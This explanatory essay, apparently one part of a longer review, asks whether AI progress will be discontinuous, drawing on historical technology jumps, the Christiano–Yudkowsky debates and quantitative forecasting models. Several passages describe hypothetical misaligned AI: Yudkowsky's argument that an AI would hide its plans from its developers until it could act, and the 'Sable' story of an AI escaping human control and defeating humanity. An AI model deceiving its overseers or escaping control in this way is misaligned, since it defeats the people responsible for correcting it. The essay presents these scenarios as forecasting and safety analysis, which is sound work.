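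The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid AI Impacts' selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't looking for jumps. He relied mostly on Wikipedia articles and his own judgement, and decided that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the jumps big and guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, or 4 of the 50 technologies (8%). The guess looks reasonable, because AI Impacts had already studied eight of his technologies and found a clear century-sized jump in three.

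Sempere rounded the 8% up to 10%. He put the yearly chance of a jump at about 1% for a technology that jumps at some point, or 0.1% for one picked at random. For AI, he raised the estimates to a 30% chance of ever jumping and a 2% yearly chance if it does, or 0.6% a year overall. He admits that he had no principled method for this adjustment.

Neither study provides much evidence about the jumps that would matter most in AI, where progress is so fast that even a one-year lead would be large. AI Impacts counted only jumps of more than ten years. The rarity of century-sized jumps is therefore good evidence against the most extreme scenarios but weak evidence against a jump of a year or two.

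### Measures that jump and measures that don't

Critics of this research point out that one can nearly always find a measure that jumps, or one that doesn't. Some of AI Impacts' own cases show how easy this is:

| Event | Size of the jump | The same event by another standard |
|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | 2,085 years in the speed of a short message | Slower than a ship for messages of more than about 1,400 words |
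| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | About 400 years in ship size, if the trend was exponential | 11 to 13 years, if the trend was already accelerating |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | 351 years in the speed of carrying a military payload across the ocean | No jump of ten years in the speed of aircraft |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | About 7,000 years in energy per weight | No clear gain in energy per dollar |

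One of Sempere's readers went further and called the distinction nearly useless. The reader argued that with enough archival work, a historian can make even the Industrial Revolution look continuous, so it is better to ask whether other groups had time to react. European ships, for example, improved gradually, but the change was sudden for the Aztecs. Sempere answered that he hadn't smoothed anything over in this way. He had counted radar as a jump because it improved so fast, even though it went through several versions during the Second World War.

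The reader's test is more useful for policy because a government or a rival company needs to know whether it will have months or days to respond, not whether a curve is mathematically continuous.

People could have predicted the 1919 jump in the speed record for crossing the Atlantic if they had tracked aircraft as well as the record. Aircraft had been improving faster than ships for years, but they couldn't make the crossing until their range reached about 1,600 miles. The record then rose about fourfold at once. A new AI method could overtake language models in the same way, after improving for years on problems that few people follow.

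Several other jumps happened because somebody suddenly decided to pay for them. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and lost money for years. The German army's Paris Gun of 1918 fired shells 25 miles into the air, compared with a previous record of about one mile. Engineers may have been able to build such a gun much earlier, but they had no good reason to do so because it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city.

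AI has less room for a surprise of this kind than it had a few years ago. In an online discussion of Sempere's estimate, one participant compared a secret trillion-dollar project with the largest AI projects of the time, which cost about $100 million. At the rate training compute was then growing, the extra spending would have put the project almost four years ahead. OpenAI alone has since committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, so a trillion dollars would now be only 20 times one company's yearly compute budget. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, 20 times the compute would put the project about thirteen months ahead, and the chips it would need don't exist.

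### Why nuclear weapons jumped

Nuclear weapons are a hard case for the view that technology advances gradually. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

Several causes together produced the jump to nuclear weapons. Fission releases far more energy per kilogram than any chemical reaction. It also has a threshold, because a chain reaction dies out unless there is enough material in one place. And physicists discovered fission so late that a bomb was worth an enormous effort as soon as they understood it was possible. The United States then spent about $23 billion, in 2018 dollars, on the Manhattan Project.

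The price of uranium and plutonium also helps explain why the first atomic bombs were such a large advance over earlier explosives. Bomb designers had so little of either material that they solved most of the practical problems on paper before they exploded anything. The first lasers had a comparable physical advantage over older sources of light, but they were almost useless because a laser was cheap to build, so researchers made a poor one first and then improved it.

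AI resembles the laser more than the bomb in this respect. Final training runs are expensive, but developers do many small experiments first. The scaling law for language models also has no equivalent of a critical mass, since a model with half the parameters is slightly worse rather than useless.

This doesn't rule out a jump from some other method. In the 1930s, a physicist couldn't have predicted nuclear weapons from the history of explosives, but could estimate the energy of fission by comparing the mass of a uranium nucleus with the masses of its fragments. People who expect a jump in AI need a similar reason, something about how intelligence works that past trends don't reflect.

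### Small improvements and slightly worse versions

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson debated the question with Eliezer Yudkowsky in a long series of blog posts. Hanson argued that innovation comes mostly from many small improvements and rarely in large lumps. A team that makes one improvement gets slightly ahead, but it still depends on thousands of improvements by other people. He later added that citations are concentrated in a few papers to much the same degree in every academic field, so AI research is probably no lumpier than other research. He also thought that a capable mind needs a huge stock of specific knowledge, which no single insight can supply.

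AI Impacts' figures mostly support Hanson. Even in trends chosen because they might contain jumps, about 86% of progress came from something other than clear jumps equal to a century of progress at the previous rate. Language models, which learn from trillions of tokens of human text, also fit his view of knowledge. He was less accurate about which kind of AI would come first. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says that Hanson expected it to be software copies of human brains, a technology that has advanced much more slowly than machine learning.

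Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, questioned this use of history in a later discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky. He argued that whether an algorithm exists that can do science as well as a person without much computing power is a fact about the physical world, and the modest impact of most past innovations doesn't change it. Bensinger is right, but nobody has seen such an algorithm, so past innovations are still a sensible starting point until someone offers more direct evidence.

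Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave the gradual view its best-known form in a 2018 essay. He argued that a slightly worse version of any technology is easier to build than the full version, and that a slightly worse version of very powerful AI would already have almost as large an effect. He therefore expected the world to change a great deal before anyone builds the most powerful systems. As a test, he predicted that the world economy would double over four years (growth of about 19% a year) before it first doubled in a single year. He put the chance of a fast takeoff instead at about a third.

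Yudkowsky disputed the second step in an exchange with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He accepted that every invention has forerunners but denied that a forerunner with 95% of the ideas has even 10% of the effect. For example, he asked which earlier paper had all but one of Bitcoin's ideas and produced a currency with a tenth as many transactions. He also expected regulation to keep early AI from showing up in economic statistics, since an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if approval takes most of a year.

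Yudkowsky's other example is an AI that wants to act against its developers. It would have reason to wait while it could hide only 95% of what it was doing, and to act once it could hide everything, so its behaviour might change suddenly even if its ability to hide improved gradually.

Christiano's argument has fitted language models well so far. Companies have found customers for each generation, and a slightly worse competitor has usually been months behind, not years. This evidence does not count against Yudkowsky's concealment example, in which an AI's behavior could change suddenly even if its capabilities grew gradually. Developers who rely on gradual progress for warning would have to detect the AI's plan while it was still waiting to act.

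### From chimpanzees to humans

Human evolution is Yudkowsky's main evidence that intelligence itself can jump. Humans and chimpanzees have very similar brains and diverged recently in evolutionary terms, but humans have reached the Moon and chimpanzees haven't come close. Natural selection shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping stone axes and outwitting other people, yet the same brains can also design nuclear power plants. Yudkowsky concludes that a small change to a chimpanzee-like brain design can produce a very wide range of new abilities at once.

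Christiano replies that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not engineering ability, and that a trait can change abruptly as a side effect when it isn't being selected for. AI developers select directly for usefulness, so if they had a system with a chimpanzee's potential, they would train it to be as useful as possible. The result would be much more capable than a real chimpanzee.

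AI Impacts makes the same reply and adds that humans may owe their success less to individual intelligence than to language, which lets a group keep and share what its members discover. If language is the main reason, an AI trained on human writing already has much of the benefit.

Yudkowsky calls Christiano's reply an argument from ignorance. He says Christiano gives a reason why AI might develop differently from human brains, then assumes without further evidence that the difference will make progress smooth. Yudkowsky thinks evolution shows at least that such a jump exists, because only a modest number of genetic changes separate humans from chimpanzees.

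The comparison between chimpanzees and humans shows that small changes in design can have huge effects, which a strong believer in gradual progress might have doubted. But it doesn't show that developers will find such a change before they have built useful systems in some other way. With language models, they built the useful systems first. A jump would now start from today's models and have less distance to cover than one from a chimpanzee to a human.

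### AI that improves itself

Yudkowsky's other main argument is that AI will eventually do AI research. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes a 2008 version, in which each improvement a system makes to its own design affects how well it makes the next one. Yudkowsky expected this loop either to fizzle out or to explode, because steady progress would need diminishing returns of almost exactly the right strength.

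The essay replies that a feedback loop can make progress extremely fast without causing a jump. A jump also requires the loop to start suddenly, with AI going from no help in research to a great deal of help. If weaker systems already help a little, progress speeds up gradually and may be very fast by the time AI matches human researchers. Grace is more sceptical of the loop itself. She notes that positive feedback is common but rarely becomes strong enough to dominate everything else.

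Events since then favour a gradual start. If METR is right that AI's help explains most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, then AI began to speed up research well before it could replace researchers. That would weaken the case for a sudden threshold, but also the case that the loop would never matter. Whether the loop dies out or accelerates sharply depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find, which forecasters try to estimate with quantitative models.

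### A small group with a brain-like method

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) makes a case for a jump that needs neither a large company nor self-improvement. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden, very large increase in an AI's abilities.) Byrnes doubts that language models will ever reach superintelligence and expects it to come from a different kind of learning algorithm that works more like the brain.

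Byrnes's evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer. It has about 100 million repeating units with broadly the same structure, and he believes they all run more or less the same learning algorithm. The instructions for building a brain also have to fit into the genome, which is fairly small. Yet this one design has learned farming, science and rocketry without modification. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core that researchers haven't found yet.

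He then estimates that a brain-like AI would need perhaps a thousandth of the compute that developers were using to train language models in 2022. Once the method did anything impressive, he estimates, reaching superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 person-years of further work, done over at most about two years. At the low end, the first training run to do anything impressive might also be the first to reach superintelligence, perhaps in the same week.

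If Byrnes is right about compute, almost anyone could afford the run. A thousandth of GPT-4's training compute is about 2.1 × 10²² operations. On H100 chips that each manage 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the cost would be

2.1 × 10²² ÷ (3 × 10¹⁴) = 7 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 19,000 chip-hours

That is about 60 chips for two weeks, or roughly $40,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of groups could train such a system once the method is known, which would make it very hard for governments to control.

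The estimate of 0 to 30 person-years depends on a contrast with language models. Language models become useful early by imitating human text, but Byrnes thinks they then struggle to go beyond what people already know. A brain-like AI would have to work everything out from scratch, as AlphaZero did in chess. It would look useless for a long time, but whatever let it reach human level would also carry it further. Byrnes thinks progress would be gradual only if some obstacle left a system impressive but took years to remove, and he can't think of one.

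Readers replying to Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* questioned nearly every step of its argument. One noted that several rival architectures have matched the transformer but none has clearly beaten it, which suggests that most gains come from scale. Another answered that the rivals may all share a weakness because they take the same overall approach. Others doubted that the brain's algorithm is simple, or wondered why neuroscientists would find it soon when they have already looked for so long. One complained that Byrnes relies mainly on intuition for his most controversial claim, that the advance will come suddenly from a small group.

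Byrnes concedes that very profitable breakthroughs rarely go undiscovered for years after they become possible. He offers Bitcoin and wheeled suitcases as exceptions, and compares the missing algorithm to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to find despite a million-dollar prize. Grace responds to this kind of argument by saying that people have discovered many simple and valuable things, yet large jumps have still been rare.

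Recent evidence counts against some of Byrnes's claims about language models. OpenAI's 372 results on open problems go beyond existing human knowledge, so imitating human text hasn't limited the models as much as he expected. His prediction that they would remain ordinary research tools, comparable to a software library, is hard to reconcile with METR's findings at Anthropic.

None of this rules out a more efficient brain-like method. But it makes it more likely that language models will help to find one, which would give the companies with the most and best models an advantage over a small group. Gundlach and colleagues' results are another reason to doubt Byrnes's argument, which depends on a method that works extremely well at small scale and that nobody has noticed there. The most valuable new methods they studied worked best at large scale.

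### One training loop from start to finish

Pretraining takes a model from random output to something like human conversation in a few months. Progress then slows because people have to invent the next improvement. Some people who expect a jump argue that a better method might avoid this slowdown, so that the same training process would take a system from random behaviour to human and then superhuman level before its developers had time to react.

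AlphaGo Zero's skill at Go rose steeply within days in a single training run, but it was not ahead of DeepMind's trend. A steep rise within one run is normal and does not indicate how far the finished model will surpass the previous one.

Christiano replies that somebody will have trained a smaller or shorter version first, and that version will already be impressive. This should hold as long as performance improves gradually with size. His argument could fail if a method didn't work at all below a certain size and the first team to reach that size went far beyond it. The addition experiments are somewhat closer to this case than the scaling law is, because small networks always failed and larger ones sometimes succeeded completely.

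A computer can also play millions of games of Go and score each one perfectly, which isn't possible for most work. It can check proofs and some programs in a similar way, but it can't practise running a company a million times and see how each attempt would turn out over ten years. A single loop is therefore most likely to go far beyond human level in areas such as mathematics and programming, where language models have already made rapid progress.

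### Copies, hardware and uneven skills

Grace's review also considers the argument that a developer can copy an AI as soon as it has trained one, so the first human-level system would soon become millions. She replies that this is true of all software. A new audio player also spreads to millions of machines, but it replaces a slightly worse audio player on each. Copying makes an existing jump more important but can't create one.

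Another argument for a decisive jump is that human brains are only about three times as large as those of chimpanzees, yet humans are far more capable, so a modest increase in hardware might greatly increase an AI's ability. But if adding hardware improved AI so easily, developers would already be using as much as they could get. They now are, which leaves little unused hardware for a sudden gain.

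A more persuasive argument is that AI's skills are uneven. To replace a person completely, a system has to be good enough at every part of the job, and by then it will be far better than a person at some parts. A self-driving car that can handle every situation on the road might be much better than a person at noticing cyclists, so cyclists could suddenly become safer when such cars became common. Grace thinks this should happen whenever one kind of system replaces another, so if it often caused large jumps, history would contain more of them. Companies also rarely replace a worker in one step, since they can hand over the tasks that AI does well and leave the rest to people.

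Grace concludes that none of these arguments gives good reason to expect a jump much more often in AI than in other technologies, though she considers the question open. Her case relies on slightly worse systems already being in use. It is strong for a better language model, which would replace last month's model, and weaker for a method like the one Byrnes imagines, which would have no useful predecessor of its own kind. But even that new system would have to compete with very capable language models, so it would be a smaller jump than it would have been in 2018.

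### A bet on the mathematics olympiad

Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find a bet because they disagreed mainly about what would happen shortly before the most powerful AI arrived. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which school students attempt six very hard problems. In November 2021, Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would be able to win a gold medal by the end of 2025. Christiano gave 8% after looking up past problems.

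In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) set out in advance what each result would mean. A gold medal would count as one bit of evidence in Yudkowsky's favour, since log₂(16/8) = 1. An observer who had trusted the two equally should then trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano, at least on this narrow question. If AI failed to win gold, Christiano would gain only log₂(0.92/0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits, because both had thought failure likely. Christiano also said a gold medal would raise his own estimate of a very rapid takeoff from 30% to 50%.

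Yudkowsky won in July 2025, when OpenAI and Google both announced that their models had solved five of the six problems. *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* reproduces OpenAI's announcement that its model had worked under the same time limits as the students, without tools or internet access. According to a comment on the original post, Christiano confirmed the result.

The outcome is better evidence about the speed of progress than about jumps. Google DeepMind had reached the silver-medal standard a year earlier, so a slightly worse system came first, as Christiano's theory predicts. OpenAI described its progress in fairly even steps, from problems that take the best students about 0.1 minutes to ones that take 1, 10 and finally 100 minutes. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already do, while the sixth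 was much harder.

Christiano had warned that the bet would be a poor test of his view. Few people had worked on automated theorem proving, so there was hardly any trend to extrapolate, and he expects smooth progress mainly where many people compete. He lost because he underestimated how fast AI would improve, which doesn't show that he was wrong to expect gradual improvement.

### A takeover by one system

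In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tell the story of an AI called Sable. A company gives Sable a new way of reasoning and runs it overnight on 200,000 chips to work on hard mathematics. During the run, Sable forms its own goals and plans how to escape human control. It later spreads beyond the company and eventually defeats humanity.

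Reviewers including Clara Collier, in the magazine *Asterisk*, and the philosopher William MacAskill objected that the argument relies on a sudden jump that the book does little to defend. In the story, one system pulls far ahead of the others. With gradual progress, there would be many systems of similar ability from several companies, and researchers would have seen weaker ones try to escape and fail. They could learn from those failures to improve their methods and use other AIs to watch for the next attempt.

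Yudkowsky and Soares think their argument holds even without a decisive jump. However gradually AI improves, there must be a first system that could defeat humanity if it tried. Developers can test their safety methods only on systems too weak to do that, and nobody can be sure the methods will still work on the first system that is strong enough. This is a more general form of the 2021 concealment argument.

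Gradual progress should reduce this problem, though not remove it. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, methods that worked on the last one are more likely to work on the next, and a rogue system would face rivals that are nearly as capable. How much this helps depends on how many weeks separate successive systems and whether the rivals would side with humanity. The story as written requires a jump, but the broader warning requires only that safety methods might fail at some point developers can't identify in advance.

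### Continuous progress can still be fast

AI progress could be fast even without a jump. People often assume otherwise, and the older term for the gradual view, "slow takeoff", encouraged this. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* notes that even Christiano's gradual scenario is much faster than any mainstream forecast. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares progress to the side of Mount Everest, which is continuous at every point but too steep to ski down. The essay describes a forecast by Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and becomes clearly superhuman within another year.

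METR's time horizons show how much AI could change without a jump. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of nearly five hours in November 2025. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months from then on, it would double ten times in three years and reach about 5,000 hours. AI would go from an afternoon's work to two and a half years of full-time work, and the horizon would never grow by more than about 21% in a month. The trend may not last that long.

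Gradual progress may bring large effects sooner. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* explains that, for a problem of the same difficulty, developers will reach human-level AI earlier if weaker AI speeds up their research. Yudkowsky objects to calling the gradual view the faster one, because people who hold it usually also think the problem is harder and expect powerful AI later.

A jump doesn't guarantee fast progress afterwards. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship than the *Great Eastern* for forty years. The pyramids of Egypt grew in height from 62.5 to 146.5 metres in about a century, after an even larger jump at the start, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

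## How forecasters build jumps and feedback into their models

AI experts disagree widely about when AI will match people at every task. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) points out that their median answer in a 2023 survey was 2047 or 2116, depending on how the question defined the milestone. Forecasters therefore build quantitative models. Some extend a trend, some estimate when a training run will be large enough to reach that milestone, and some calculate how compute and research labour together produce progress. Nearly all these models assume that progress is smooth, so forecasters have to represent a jump as a change to one of the inputs.

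### Extending a trend

The simplest method is to fit a straight line to ECI, or to the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and extend it to see when it will reach a given level. Forecasters have also extrapolated revenue this way. AI Futures Project put frontier AI revenue at about $20 billion a year in late 2025, growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion a year, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The project gives this result some weight, but acknowledges that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off.

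A trend line treats a jump as an error in one data point. Because there are few frontier models, that one point can change the line's slope. Suppose the best scores in five successive years rise by 15 points a year, except that a jump puts the last score 10 points above the trend. The best-fitting line then rises by 17 points a year. Five years after the jump, it is 16 points above the original trend, although the jump was 10 points and may not last.

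A forecaster can avoid this by allowing a break in the trend, as Epoch AI did when it gave reasoning models their own trend line. That works only once the new models exist, so some people use their own judgment to estimate the chance of the next break. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads AI Futures Project, has suggested a chance of maybe 8% a year of a breakthrough that would lead to superhuman coding. At that rate, the chance over five years is about 34%.

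Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) relied even more on a jump. If the trend at the time continued, AI seemed unlikely to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, so most scenarios in which AI fully automated AI research by then involved a fairly large breakthrough that pushed progress above the trend.

### Waiting for a large enough run

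Other forecasters estimate how much compute a human-level system would need, then predict when somebody will have that much. They have usually based the estimate on the human brain. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec used the brain's operations per second to predict human-level AI in 2010, and in 1999 he revised the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each used the same method and predicted the late 2020s.

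In her 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra estimated the compute needed to train a brain-like system, rather than to run one. She converted expected progress in algorithms into extra compute and arrived at a median date of 2050.

In such a model, one run will be the first to meet the requirement, but the size of the largest run grows smoothly until then. The model treats a new method as a compute multiplier, and even a multiplier of 10 brings forward the date when a run meets the requirement by only about ten months. That is small compared with the uncertainty about the requirement, which covered many orders of magnitude in Cotra's report.

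The report's estimate of algorithmic progress turned out to be much too low. Cotra assumed that the compute needed for a given result would halve every two to three years, but Ho and colleagues later found that it halved about every eight months for language models. Over ten years, halving every two and a half years cuts the compute needed by a factor of 16, while halving every eight months cuts it by a factor of about 33,000. If training compute grew fivefold a year, it would take nearly five extra years of growth to make up the difference.

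One explanation for the error in the 2050 date is that Cotra had only one study of algorithmic progress to work from, on image recognition, and rounded its estimate down after weighing other considerations. This is simpler than the explanation some readers have wondered about, that there was social pressure to give a respectable date.

### Models in which research has a price

Growth models are an attempt to explain the rate of algorithmic progress, which compute-based models take as given. The two best known are the Full Takeoff Model, which Tom Davidson published in 2023, and Epoch AI's GATE. Like Cotra's report, both base the training requirement on the brain, but they divide research on software and hardware into many tasks. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more of these tasks, more research gets done, and effective compute grows faster.

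To convert research into better software, both use a type of equation that economists developed to explain technological progress:

growth rate of software = k × (research effort)^λ ÷ (software level)^β

The software level is how much the field gets out of each unit of compute. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds progress up, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If effort stays constant, progress slows as the software improves. Until recently, companies kept progress going by hiring more people and buying more chips.

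This equation has no separate term for a new method, so a transformer and thirty small improvements have the same effect if they add up to the same gain. The closest thing to a jump is a small gap between the effective compute AI needs to do 20% of research tasks and the amount it needs to do all of them. At 15-fold annual growth, the field would cross a 10,000-fold gap in 3.4 years and a 100-fold gap in 1.7, even without any speedup from AI's help.

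Davidson's original settings for the Full Takeoff Model gave a prediction of human-level AI in 2040. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and updated figures move the prediction to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE's median settings give 2034.

### The AI Futures Model

AI Futures Project's own model keeps the research equation but estimates the requirement from what current AI can do. Its December 2025 version has three stages. The first ends with an "automated coder", an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The second ends with a "superhuman AI researcher", which also has the best human researcher's taste (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them). In the last stage, AI improves itself without human researchers.

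The original version set the requirement for an automated coder by extending METR's time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method has a serious weakness, because nobody knows what time horizon would be long enough, or whether any finite one would be. In August 2026 they added forecasts based on revenue and on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

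The uplift method is simple enough to work by hand. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the forecasters assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and a requirement of 20:

log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

This gives an automated coder in about May 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months would bring the date forward to November 2027, so small disagreements about the recent trend can shift the forecast by months.

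The full model adds changes in compute, hiring and AI's own contribution to research. It runs thousands of simulations with different settings, some measured and the rest educated guesses. But it still assumes smooth progress, since each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of ECI points. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, warned in August that the inputs did not precisely reflect a rumoured backlog of unused pretraining improvements, which might make progress in 2026 faster than the trend. OpenAI's published losses later suggested that the backlog had existed.

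### How one model speeds up the next

In these growth models, one AI system can raise the later rate of progress only by helping to build its successors. Its contribution is the difference between the help it gives and the help researchers would have got from the best alternative. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback into three links:

higher ECI → more research labour → more total research effort → higher ECI

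Each arrow can be weak or strong, and METR's report on Anthropic changed Davidson's view of them by different amounts.

The link from capability to labour is how much more research a better model can do. Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he had believed. ECI rose by about two years' worth of progress over the period, much less than he would have expected such a large increase in labour to require.

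More labour then has to increase total research effort. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so a company with ten times the labour and the same chips may get much less than ten times the effort. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled although its training compute grew no faster than before. Davidson takes this as evidence against the most extreme view, that extra labour barely helps unless compute growth also speeds up. It is little evidence for or against the more moderate view, which he finds plausible, that compute limits the speed-up to several times today's pace.

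Davidson became more cautious about this link within a week. In the first version of the post, on 12 November 2026, Davidson wrote that the doubling ruled out strong bottleneck views and called the link "stronger than I thought". By 18 November, Davidson had changed that description to "slightly stronger".

The last link, from effort back to capability, depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. If part of Anthropic's speed-up came from progress becoming easier, as it did when RL began to work, then each unit of effort produces more progress than forecasters had assumed. Davidson updated his view of this link slightly. He adds that anyone who doubts that AI supplied the extra labour should update more, unless hiring or experiment compute also sped up a lot.

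### When the loop sustains itself

Feedback can make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely. To see the difference, suppose AI does all the research, compute stays fixed, and research effort rises in proportion to the software level. The research equation becomes

growth rate of software = k × (software level)^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, better software grows faster still. If β is larger, each improvement makes the next one take longer. Forecasters usually state the condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is roughly the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. With λ = 1 and a first doubling that takes four months, the next ones take:

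| r | 2nd doubling | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total for five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.2 months | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 13 months |
| 1.0 | 4.0 months | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 20 months |
| 0.7 | 5.4 months | 7.2 | 9.8 | 13.1 | 40 months |

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) estimates r by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. In image recognition, for example, the best systems became twice as efficient to run every 15 months between 2012 and 2017. If research effort doubled every 20 months, r would be about 1.3, and if it doubled every 12 months, 0.8.

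Eth and Davidson look at several areas of AI and computer science and conclude that r is probably above 1, but they measure effort mainly by the number of researchers. Compute for experiments was also growing quickly in those years, and if it caused some of the progress, researchers alone would achieve less.

They treat this problem as one of two things that could slow the loop. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, research effort is proportional to √(labour × compute). With compute fixed, effort then grows only as the square root of labour, and r has to exceed 2 rather than 1. Better algorithms might offset this by reducing the compute each experiment needs. If that compute falls in proportion to the algorithmic gains, the same chips can run ever more experiments, and the condition returns to r > 1. This would help less if the most valuable methods can be found only through very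 large experiments.

Training time also slows the feedback loop. A better method can't speed up the loop until a model trained with it is ready to do research, and a large run takes months. If methods become eight times as efficient, a developer can make the next run a quarter as long and still double its effective compute. But the shorter run gives up the rest of the eightfold gain, so training time still slows the loop. When AI Futures Project added training runs to its model in August 2026, very fast takeoffs became less likely in its forecasts.

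Eth and Davidson stress that none of this requires a jump. If they are right about r, the first AI that can fully automate AI research could lead to far more advanced systems within months.

### Cotra's calculation

METR found that Anthropic's capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast as before. Cotra works backwards from this to estimate how much AI must have sped up Anthropic's researchers.

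Training compute was growing no faster than before, so effective compute could grow twice as fast only if methods improved more than twice as fast. If a share s of the earlier growth came from better methods, and these now improve a times as fast, then

(1 − s) + s × a = 2, so a = 1 + 1/s

Methods now have to improve 2.5 times as fast if they supplied two thirds of the earlier growth, and 3 times as fast if they supplied half. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable, but widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, which would put methods' share of growth at s = 0.41 and require them to improve about 3.5 times as fast.

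Researchers need compute to find better methods, and Cotra assumes that it matters about as much as their labour:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ labour^0.5 × (experiment compute)^0.5

Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function. If experiment compute stays on its old trend, labour has to be multiplied by the square of the speed-up. At the low end, a twofold speed-up takes 4 times the labour, and at the high end, a threefold speed-up takes 9 times.

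That would be enough to double the pace at first, but not to sustain it. A company whose methods improve 2.5 times as fast gets through two and a half years' worth of ideas in one year. At the old pace, it would have had another year and a half to hire people and buy chips before reaching the hardest of those ideas, so AI has to make up for the people and chips it hasn't had time to add. The required uplift keeps growing even while the pace of progress stays constant. Cotra guesses that the required uplift is now about 10, but says that substantially more or less is plausible.

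An uplift of 10 means that each researcher does ten days' work in a day. This helps more than having ten times as many researchers, because they would get in one another's way. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 12 in informal polls, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. If the speed-up compounds as models improve, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

### If compute deserves more of the credit

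The equal weights matter a lot. In general, labour has to rise to a^(1/w), where w is the weight on labour and 1 − w the weight on compute:

| Weight on labour | Uplift needed for methods to improve 2 times as fast | 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 39 |

The 0.55 comes from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. If compute matters much more than labour, as in the last row, AI could explain what METR measured only by making researchers implausibly productive. A forecaster who holds that view should doubt that AI caused most of the doubling.

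In a Cobb-Douglas function, labour can also replace compute without limit, whereas Davidson's moderate bottleneck view puts a ceiling on that substitution. Anthropic's researchers might already be near the ceiling, in which case the calculation would fit the past year but not the next one.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) questions another assumption, that experiment compute stayed on trend. Tadepalli notes that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause, but not faster growth in experiment compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. By Greenblatt's formula, having twice as much experiment compute as the old trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helped no more than before.

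Extra experiment compute greatly reduces the uplift that AI has to supply. Under Greenblatt's weights, labour has to rise 5.3-fold for methods to improve 2.5 times as fast if experiment compute stays on trend. It has to rise only threefold if experiment compute is twice its trend level, and only 2.5-fold if compute rises by the same factor as labour. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that AI's share of the acceleration then falls below half. Dividing METR's 80% between labour and compute according to Greenblatt's weights would leave AI with 44%.

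The objection is a convincing criticism of the calculation, but Anthropic hasn't published how much compute its experiments used. The objection also weakens the forecast of runaway feedback, because a company can move chips from other uses to experiments for a while but can't keep doubling them every few months. AI is still relevant, since it was part of the reason the extra chips were worth buying.

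Tadepalli also doubts the polls, in which Anthropic's staff answered with emoji reactions on Slack. He had earlier used an uplift of 7 himself, but by Greenblatt's formula that would make frontier AI worth as much to Anthropic as an 11-fold increase in experiment compute:

7^(0.55/0.45) ≈ 10.8

Anthropic should then prefer losing 91% of its experiment compute to losing the AI and, by a similar calculation, should prefer to fire 98% of its researchers. OpenAI asked its own researchers about such trade-offs for *Research acceleration* (2026). The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of only about 1.3, enough to speed up overall progress by 10% to 12%.

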